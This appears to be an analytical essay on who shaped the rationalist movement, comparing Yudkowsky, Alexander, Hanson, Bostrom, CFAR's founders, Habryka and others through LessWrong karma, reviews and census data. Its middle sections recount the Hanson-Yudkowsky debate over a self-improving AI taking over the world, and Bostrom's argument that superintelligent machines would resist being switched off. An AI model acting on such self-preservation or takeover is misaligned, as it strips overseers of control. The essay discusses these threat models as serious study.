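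Alexander may get more deference on matters of fact because he asks for less. *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), a hostile blog post, argues that his style suggests an intellectual seriousness that does not hold up on close examination. The post is too sweeping, since he has often corrected himself in public, but his claims can be harder to check than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky mostly reasons from general principles, so a patient reader can follow the steps and reject one of them, whereas Alexander often summarises dozens of medical or psychological studies that few readers will look up. If three of the fifty items in one of his link posts are wrong, that is a good record for a blog, but a reader who trusts him will believe all fifty until a commenter finds the errors.

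## How the two compare with the movement's other founders

Rationalists also trust people other than Yudkowsky and Alexander, several of whom started or run things the movement depends on. The economist Robin Hanson has the oldest claim to being a founder among them. Yudkowsky first published what became the Sequences on Overcoming Bias, where Hanson was lead editor.

### Robin Hanson's ideas

Hanson teaches at George Mason University. He has degrees in physics and philosophy, and he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. His university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists more than ninety academic publications, so he brought Overcoming Bias an academic standing that Yudkowsky lacked.

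Signalling is one of Hanson's main subjects. He has argued, for example, that people buy more medical care than improves their health, because paying for a relative's treatment shows that they care. Economists and biologists had studied signalling before him, but he applied it to almost everything, including politics and school. Alexander used the idea in "The Toxoplasma Of Rage" to explain why people defend doubtful accusations.

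His other main subject is prediction markets. If traders pay 70 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, they are treating the event as about 70% likely, and anyone who thinks they are wrong can profit by trading against them. Hanson wants governments to use such markets to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. Voters might choose higher income per person as the goal. Traders would then bet on future income in two markets, one for the case where a tax reform passes and one for the case where it doesn't. Bets on the case that didn't happen would be refunded. If the prices implied an income of $82,000 with the reform and $80,000 without it, the government would pass the reform. But the prices may differ even if the reform has no effect, because traders may expect it to pass only if the economy is already doing well.

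No government has adopted futarchy, but rationalists took up forecasting and betting with enthusiasm. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 16% of respondents considered themselves members of the forecasting community and another 33% answered "sorta". One of LessWrong's fifty highest-scoring posts is about making bets with small children. Hanson therefore helped set the movement's agenda and influenced people outside it. According to the Alignment Forum, the economist Tyler Cowen described one of his own books as "an (attempted) rebuttal to Robin".

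### The debate over a sudden intelligence explosion

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world before anyone could respond. Yudkowsky called this "FOOM". MIRI later published the exchange as a 730-page ebook. They were friendly opponents, and their postscript includes a post by Hanson agreeing that people should sign up for cryonics.

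Yudkowsky started from the fact that researchers have improved almost everything except the brains they think with. An AI able to rewrite its own program could use each improvement to find the next. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Adding uranium had little effect until each atom that split caused, on average, slightly more than one other to split. After that, the reaction grew by itself.

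In a simple version of this comparison, each improvement leads to k further improvements of the same size. If k is less than 1, a single improvement eventually produces a total of:

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 2 if k is 0.5, and 10 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky thought a small team might cross this threshold suddenly, because small differences in design can have enormous effects. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and work in much the same way, but only humans have built cities. He thought the team's AI could overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours.

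Hanson also expected fast change. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Farming made growth about 280 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. Another speedup of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. He thought AI, probably in the form of computer copies of human brains, might well cause this.

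Hanson doubted that a single project could do it alone. Innovation usually consists of many small discoveries in many places, and companies buy, copy or hire what they lack. In terms of the formula, if each improvement in the world economy leads to 1.1 others, the economy grows without limit. But if one project makes only 1% of the improvements it uses, each of its own improvements leads to about 0.011 more within the project. The project therefore has to keep trading with everyone else and grows at about the same rate as they do. Hanson also thought that a capable mind needs a vast stock of knowledge more than it needs a clever design.

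Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson preferred theories that had been tested against past data, such as the economics of growth, and he pointed out that nobody had tested Yudkowsky's account of self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied that the economists' data all came from a period when human brains stayed the same, so it could not show what would happen if the researchers themselves became smarter. Both points are reasonable, which is partly why the debate did not settle anything.

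Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. A blogger at the economics site Econlib agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence would develop gradually and in many places, but was surprised that he found the idea plausible at all.

Language models have since given each side some support. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on knowledge would suggest, and several companies have kept pace with one another. But the models also improved faster than either man expected. In a later exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky counted the progress from running AI on thousands of chips as a failure of Hanson's arguments that AI would not scale quickly, though he admitted this would have been hard to predict in 2008.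 He has also conceded that AI advanced earlier, and with less self-improvement, than he had told Hanson it would. METR's 2026 estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic supports Yudkowsky's claim about feedback, but it is not evidence that one project will leave all the others behind.

### Why Overcoming Bias did not become the centre

Hanson had the first blog, a university position and an equal share in the movement's best-known debate, yet rationalists gathered on LessWrong, partly because it let any reader publish. According to Midas Oracle's *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson’s group blog on truth discovery*, Hanson once distinguished a forum, whose contributors mainly talk to each other, from a blog, whose contributors write for other people. In both, the public could comment, but a small group of scholars wrote the posts. Until Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, readers who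 liked his essays and wanted to write one had to go elsewhere.

Hanson also chose not to compete. LessWrong's *Robin Hanson* records that he turned Overcoming Bias into his personal blog after LessWrong opened. Midas Oracle, a blog about prediction markets, called the removal of other people's posts a "purge", though it noted that four posts by the economist Justin Wolfers remained. Hanson did not arrange his own posts into a course or tell readers that they were learning an art. He usually offered a provocative explanation of some ordinary behaviour and moved on to another the next day.

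Hanson kept an audience this way that was nearly as large as LessWrong's among respondents to the 2016 census. But his readers had little to do except read and argue in the comments, while LessWrong's could become authors and organise meetups.

### Nick Bostrom and academic authority

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which sponsored Overcoming Bias and closed in 2024. He was writing about threats to human survival before Overcoming Bias or LessWrong existed. In a 2002 paper, he defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He knew Hanson and Yudkowsky from the 1990s, when a few hundred enthusiasts known as extropians debated AI, cryonics and life extension online.

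Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the argument about AI risk for readers who didn't read blogs. Like Yudkowsky, he argues that intelligence does not guarantee human values, and that machines with very different goals would still seek resources and try to avoid being switched off. If one of them gained a decisive lead, its goals could determine the future. Much of the book is about how to control such a machine or give it better goals.

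Bostrom often cites Yudkowsky and discusses at length Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it were better informed. The two also wrote a chapter together on the ethics of AI. Bostrom added to Yudkowsky's work by considering slower and more decentralised ways for AI to develop, describing them as possibilities rather than certainties, and putting the arguments in a form that other philosophers could criticise.

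Bostrom is Yudkowsky's strongest rival for the credit of putting AI risk on the agenda outside LessWrong. As an Oxford professor, he could get a hearing from scientists, officials and donors who would have ignored someone without a degree. His role inside the movement is smaller. He did not write its introductory essays or take much part in its discussions, and he is not among the 50 LessWrong users with the most karma. Rationalists who read his book had often already met its argument in Yudkowsky's essays.

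### CFAR's founders

Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Andrew Critch and Michael "Valentine" Smith founded CFAR to teach what the Sequences had mostly just described. Workshop participants spent several days practising techniques with instructors. In one exercise, a participant imagines that it is a month later and their plan has failed. If this does not surprise them, they name the most likely cause, change the plan to deal with it, and repeat the exercise until failure would be a real surprise. Few people who read about this exercise go on to try it with a plan of their own, but at a workshop the instructors make sure that participants do.

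Salamon is the least famous of the people who most affected what rationalists do. Her essay "Humans Are Not Automatically Strategic" (2010) points out that people with a goal often don't ask how they would know if they had achieved it, or which method works best. It is one of the fifty highest-scoring posts on LessWrong. Her 2016 appeal began the attempts to revive the forum.

Galef reached a different audience. From 2010 she hosted the podcast *Rationally Speaking*, where she questioned scientists and philosophers, and in 2021 she published *The Scout Mindset*. The book contrasts a soldier, who defends a belief, with a scout, who wants an accurate map. Yudkowsky had already remarked that people treat arguments as soldiers, and the map was his favourite image. But Galef adds practical tests, such as checking whether you are being fair to a politician by imagining that someone from the other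 party had done the same thing. She doesn't ask readers to learn a special vocabulary or worry about AI.

CFAR ran dozens of workshops over about a decade. Alexander, reviewing Galef's book, described it as her attempt to write down what she learned from them. Workshops reach far fewer people than texts. Sixty workshops with 30 participants each would have taught 1,800 people. LessWrong had about 4.2 million users in 2025. If one in a thousand of them read an essay carefully that year, the essays would have reached more than twice as many people as all the workshops.

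Numbers of this kind don't measure what the participants did next. One member of LessWrong's staff had mentored at a dozen CFAR workshops before joining the team, and a workshop that produced a few such people could matter more than thousands of casual readers. But CFAR chose many participants because they were already promising, so it is hard to tell how much the workshops changed them. Galef's influence is also hard to measure. She probably introduced rationalist ideas to many people who never visited LessWrong, and the forum's censuses would have missed them.

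### Oliver Habryka and control of the venue

Oliver Habryka's kind of power is the easiest to identify. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so he and his staff can ban users, reject posts and set the rules for what appears on the front page. Weber would have called this legal authority. It belongs to whoever holds the position, so users have to obey Habryka's moderators even if they think his essays are terrible.

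Lightcone also owns Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley, where it hosts conferences, courses and visiting researchers. More than 600 people came to its 2025 conference for bloggers, whose featured guests included Yudkowsky, Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*, Alexander credited Lightcone with "the hard work" behind many of the resources rationalists enjoy. The organisation designed the website for *AI 2027* and the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

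A residency in November 2025 showed how much an organiser can change a forum. Forty-one writers paid to come to Lighthaven and publish something every day for a month. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month, or 28%, and 11 of the 20 with the most karma. Their posts averaged 50 points, compared with 28 for everyone else's. Some of the difference may be due to residents voting for each other's posts. Still, few single essays can have changed the front page so much, and Habryka did not have to write the posts or choose their subjects.

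Habryka's power depends on money, and Yudkowsky and Alexander need much less of it to write. In 2025 Lighthaven earned about $3.2 million and cost $3.6 million, including $1 million in mortgage interest. Habryka expected to close Lightcone if it raised less than $1.4 million for the following year. By June 2026 Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* had raised $1,457,155. The largest donors on LessWrong's list are two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, who gave about $1 million each. Habryka is fourth, with $290,750.

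Some rationalists object to how he uses this position. One critic urged people not to donate, accused him of putting personal conflicts above shared goals, and complained that Lighthaven had hosted an event with Sam Altman. The same critic thought the LessWrong community had better norms than the organisation running it. People can keep using a forum because everyone else is there, without accepting its owner as a leader.

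### Later writers and measures of standing

Four other writers have a strong claim to influence on LessWrong. The pseudonymous Gwern Branwen publishes long essays on statistics, psychology and AI on his website. In 2020 he argued that language models would keep getting more capable as companies made them larger, which many researchers then doubted. Zvi Mowshowitz became widely read for his summaries of the evidence on Covid-19 and now covers AI news every week. Paul Christiano wrote much of the alternative to Yudkowsky's view of AI safety. In 1998 the cryptographer Wei Dai proposed a form of digital money that the inventor of Bitcoin later cited. On LessWrong, Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. MIRI's researchers built on this idea.

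LessWrong's public records allow a rough comparison. In the table, the karma totals are from June 2026, and the fifty highest-scoring posts of all time are from GreaterWrong's April 2026 list. The printed collection is LessWrong's *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, a set of books containing 41 of the best essays of 2018.

| Writer | Karma | Rank by karma | Posts in the all-time top 50 | Posts in the top 50 of the 2023 review | In the printed collection |
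|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 163,110 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Gwern | 81,987 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Habryka | 61,169 | 5 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Mowshowitz | 60,155 | 6 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Wei Dai | 46,193 | 8 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Alexander | 45,560 | 9 | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Christiano | 28,705 | 23 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Salamon | 21,150 | 35 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Hanson | Below 15,929 | Outside the top 50 | 0 | 0 | No |

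Yudkowsky has almost exactly twice as much karma as anyone else, but karma adds up over the years and counts comments as well as posts, so it rewards persistence. In the discussion *Eliezer passes 100000 karma points*, one user recalled having a comment fall below zero only once, so users could expect almost any reasonable comment to raise their total. The user ranked just below Alexander, wedrifid, earned most of his points by commenting.

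The list of top posts avoids that problem but has others. It favours recent posts, because more people now vote. Alexander has five posts on the list despite this, all from 2009 to 2012, before he opened Slate Star Codex. Readers also keep voting for whatever the site recommends. The fourth-highest post of all time, and Yudkowsky's second-highest, is his preface to the Sequences, which has 779 points and only 15 comments. Its rank probably reflects its place at the front of the book more than its quality. GreaterWrong gives no author for six of the fifty posts, so some writers' counts may be slightly too low.

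The annual review is meant to correct for fashion. Users nominate and review posts that are at least a year old, then vote. In the review of posts from 2022, each voter had 500 points to divide among 168 posts, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. The voters are a small and experienced group, with 363 taking part in the 2024 edition. People with more karma have more influence, so writers who have already done well help decide which writers do well next. In earlier years, the votes of users with at least 1,000 karma counted three times as much as others. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reports that a finer scale replaced this rule.

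Even so, this group no longer puts either man first. Christiano came first in the 2019 review, when two of Alexander's pieces were in the top six. In the 2023 results, Soares and Raymond Arnold, a member of the site's staff, each had three posts in the top fifty, while Yudkowsky had two. Alexander's only entry came 142nd out of 214. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith won the 2024 review and had six posts in the top fifty, according to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*.

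All of these measures miss what people publish elsewhere, which is unfair to Hanson and Galef, and above all to Alexander. The 2016 census is better in this respect because it asked about blogs. After Slate Star Codex, the listed blog with the most regular readers was Ozy Brennan's Thing of Things, with 21% of respondents, ahead of Yudkowsky's Facebook page at 19%. The Unit of Caring, a Tumblr blog, had 16%, Soares's blog 9% and Gwern's site 7%. The organiser chose the list mostly from personal knowledge of what rationalists read, and left out at least one blog that many respondents then wrote in. The answers seem fairly honest, though, since only two people claimed to regularly read a blog that the organiser had invented to catch liars.

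### Who would have filled the roles

Yudkowsky and Alexander deserve more credit if nobody else would soon have done the same work. Some possible replacements, including Hanson, Bostrom and Wei Dai, were active before LessWrong and would have gone on writing about prediction markets, existential risk and decision theory without it. The programmer Eric Raymond has also described learning similar habits of thought from General Semantics and science fiction decades earlier, in an essay that is now the tenth-highest-ranked post on LessWrong.

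Many of the others who might have taken Yudkowsky's place got involved through him. CFAR grew out of his movement and drew heavily on his essays. One member of LessWrong's current staff found the site through HPMOR in 2012 and then interned briefly at MIRI. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the others would have managed perfectly well without Yudkowsky, because many of them might never have been involved.

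Yudkowsky would have been hardest to replace as a founder and recruiter. Hanson was in the best position to start a forum but chose to have a personal blog. In the 2016 census, 26.4% of respondents had found LessWrong through Yudkowsky's novel HPMOR, 11.7% through Slate Star Codex, 3.9% through Overcoming Bias and 1.1% through Gwern. Some of the novel's readers would have arrived anyway, but even if half of them had, HPMOR would still account for the presence of 13% of respondents, more than three times as many as came through Overcoming Bias. Another 8.3% had been there since the Overcoming Bias days and could have come for either of its main writers.

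It is less clear that the movement needed Yudkowsky for its canon. Readers could have learned about biases from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), and Galef wrote a clearer introduction than the Sequences. But her book came out twelve years after LessWrong opened, and neither book connects probability, the meaning of words and the dangers of AI in a single system, as the Sequences do. Without Yudkowsky, there would probably still have been popular books on reasoning, but much less reason for their readers to think of themselves as a group.

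Bostrom would probably have drawn some philosophers and donors to AI risk on his own, though more slowly and with a different book. Other people can also write the movement's rules for discussion. Duncan Sabien's "Basics of Rationalist Discourse" came tenth in the 2023 review, and three other posts on the subject, each by a different author, were also ranked.

Alexander was easier to replace in some ways, because he founded no institution that the others needed. Several good essayists were writing for the same readers, and without Slate Star Codex they might have shared its audience. But his blog had more than three times as many regular readers as Brennan's in 2016, and no other writer seems to have explained the movement to so many outsiders. Without him, LessWrong and the field of AI safety would probably still have existed, but fewer people outside them would have known or cared what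 rationalists thought.

### Whether journalists exaggerate their importance

A sceptic could argue that the two men are famous mainly because journalists need individuals to write about. A reporter with a thousand words has no room to explain karma or introduce the 23 contributors to a printed collection, but can easily describe a self-taught man who predicts doom and a psychiatrist who deleted his blog. The next reporter reads that article and calls the same people. Raymond Arnold, who has the third-highest karma on LessWrong and helps to run it, is hardly known outside the forum.

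Credit can shift as people retell a story. The computer scientist Gasarch wrote in *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory* that Yudkowsky and Hanson had founded LessWrong. In his later *Review of The Engines of Cognition*, he used nearly the same sentence but left out Hanson. The later version was more accurate, since Hanson had started the blog that preceded LessWrong, not LessWrong itself. But a reader who saw only the second review would not learn that Hanson had anything to do with the movement's origins.

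Journalists seem to have had little influence on members' opinions of the founders. In the 2023 census, only 1% of respondents had found LessWrong through a favourable news story, compared with 45% through HPMOR or Alexander's blogs. Yudkowsky's karma came from users, and both men had most of their readers before newspapers paid them much attention. Members themselves name leaders when they explain the movement to outsiders. *How I’d Introduce LessWrong to an Outsider* begins with Yudkowsky and calls him "really, really smart", then says the same of Hanson.

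That member chose Hanson as the second name, as Gasarch did at first. People who think of the movement as a forum and its origins will tend to pair Yudkowsky with Hanson, while those who think of it as a readership will choose Alexander. The sceptic is also right about recent work. Judging by the forum's own reviews, journalists still name the people who wrote its best posts several years ago. But the reviews measure only who is writing well now, and newcomers still read the older essays first.

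The following table applies the six roles to everyone with a serious claim.

| Person | Founder | Author of the canon | Recruiter | Setter of rules | Setter of the agenda | Authority others defer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | LessWrong and MIRI | Main author | Strongest single source, through HPMOR | Early norms and moderation | AI risk | Some, with much open dissent |
| Alexander | His own blogs | Second author | Second, and rising | Charity and honesty | Moloch, political tribes | Some, mostly on facts |
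| Hanson | Overcoming Bias | Minor | Small | Betting on disagreements | Signalling, prediction markets | Little sign of it |
| Bostrom | Future of Humanity Institute | *Superintelligence*, mainly for outsiders | Unmeasured | None | AI risk among academics and donors | Strong outside the forum |
| Salamon | CFAR, with others | One leading essay | Through workshops | Practical techniques | Helped start LessWrong's revival | Little sign of it |
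| Galef | CFAR, with others | *The Scout Mindset*, mainly for outsiders | Unmeasured | Tests of fairness | Minor | Little sign of it |
| Habryka | The rebuilt LessWrong, with others | Minor | Through events and residencies | Enforces them as administrator | Through the front page and programmes | Obeyed because of his position |
| Gwern | None | Minor | About 1% in 2016 | Minor | Growth of language models | Some, on AI forecasts |
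| Mowshowitz | None | Minor | Unmeasured | Minor | Weekly AI news | Unmeasured |
| Christiano | None on the forum | Central for AI safety researchers | Among researchers | Minor | Alternatives to Yudkowsky's approach | Strong on AI risk |
| Wei Dai | None | Central for decision theory | Unmeasured | Minor | Decision theory | Little sign of it |
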